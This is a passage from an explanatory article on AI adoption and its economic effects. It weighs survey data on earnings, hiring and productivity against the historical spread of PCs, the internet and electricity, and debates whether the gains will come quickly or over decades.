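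New apps have multiplied in the Apple and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. These apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

According to Anthropic's account of its own staff, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at the company have worked more hours in total than people since March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct personally were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet waiting for a person to reply was a bottleneck, taking up about 80% of a session for those agents, and setting up and supervising AI had grown from 10% of sessions to 22% in about half a year.

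### Profits, jobs and productivity

Survey answers about company earnings show less change than programmers' records do. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. But 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same as in 2025. The share who called the effect significant and put it at 5% of EBIT or more was also unchanged, at about 6%.

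Meanwhile, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Both figures are opinions, mostly those of managers, and McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap between them. Saving an hour a day may not affect profit if the hour goes into longer reports or if a colleague's approval still takes a week. About 20% of respondents said AI's running costs had limited their use of it.

In the four-country survey, nine out of ten executives said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Danish government records also show essentially no effect on wages or hours in 11 occupations where chatbots had become common, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), an American research centre. In the February Census survey, 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI.

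AI may affect hiring before it affects employment. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers for *Working with AI*, a report from November 2026. Only two said that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI, and ten had increased it. Most of the benefits they described were more work done or better service, rather than lower costs. Anthropic chose these firms from its own customers, so the shares don't apply to firms in general.

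Economists disagree about whether larger gains are on their way. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) sets out the optimistic explanation, known as the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend money and time on training and new procedures, which lowers measured productivity, and the return comes later. On this view the flat 37% is what one would expect in 2026. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a reason to expect little even later. His estimate multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take on by the average cost saving on them:

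4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is his upper estimate of the productivity gain over ten years. The multiplication is sound, but the 4.6% is based on what models could do a few years ago, and it leaves out new products and other things people didn't do before.

### The comparison with computers and the internet

The claim that generative AI has spread faster than any earlier technology comes mainly from the Real-Time Population Survey. In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point with data. Around New Year 2026, the polling company Verasight found that 64% of American adults had used AI in the past month, and calculated that AI was spreading about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s.

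This comparison depends on the starting dates. The PC's three years start with IBM's first model in 1981, although hobbyists had bought home computers since the 1970s. If generative AI were counted from GPT-3 in 2020 instead of ChatGPT in 2022, it would have taken four years to reach 40%, and its lead over the internet would be much smaller.

The price of trying the technology differs even more. In 1981 a PC cost thousands of dollars, and a family bought one to use for years. A chatbot is free and runs on a phone the user already owns, over an internet that took decades to build. A product like that can be expected to spread quickly at first, but this doesn't show that people's work will change equally fast.

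Adoption by firms is less dramatic. From November 2025 to October 2026, the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, half would use it by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. New technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, so this only illustrates the current pace.

### Whether adoption has to be slow

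Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the slower process of organisations rearranging their work around a product. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once engineers had put a small motor on each machine and changed the factory's layout. Testing and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine and driving.

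Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the comparison with the PC because it counts a person who has tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day. They cite the 2024 survey's estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If it saves a quarter of those hours, total working time falls by less than 1%.

One objection to using electricity as a precedent is that a factory needed a new building, while a general-purpose model needs only a new instruction for each task. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that each generation of computing has reduced the effort of getting a machine to do something new, but they don't think this shortens the time people take to change contracts, habits and laws.

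Some of the evidence supports the reply. Generative AI passed 20% adoption in four out of five occupations within four years, without anyone having to build a product for each one. Learning to use it for one task also seems to make the next one easier. Bick and colleagues found that workers with one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks, and that experienced users applied it to more of their work. A specialised tool can't spread through a job this way. General models also make it cheaper to build the software around them. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a program because it could make its own with AI.

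The figures on how much people use AI fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. The executives' 1.5 hours a week is only slightly above the top of the range Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for 2024, and executives are probably heavier users than most employees. Clerical workers use generative AI less than researchers had predicted from the tasks in clerical jobs, and Bick and colleagues suggest that data-protection rules and modest technical skills hold these workers back. Some people with more freedom to organise their work use it more than predicted. The models are the same for both groups, which suggests that workplaces account for part of the difference.

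However, use may be shallow simply because AI can't yet do much of the work. Predictions of what AI can do explained at most 53% of the differences between occupations, but several of these predictions are years old, and in July 2026 the best model failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Firms that don't give such work to AI aren't slow to adapt, and they might move quickly once a model can do it. The surveys can't separate limited capability from institutional delay, because in both cases a worker still does the task by hand.

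Even where the models are already good enough, reorganising work around them takes effort. One law firm in *Working with AI* let AI write the first drafts of some documents, so its junior lawyers lost the drafting practice they used to learn from. The firm had to create a new way to train them, in which a junior and a senior lawyer correct the AI's draft together.
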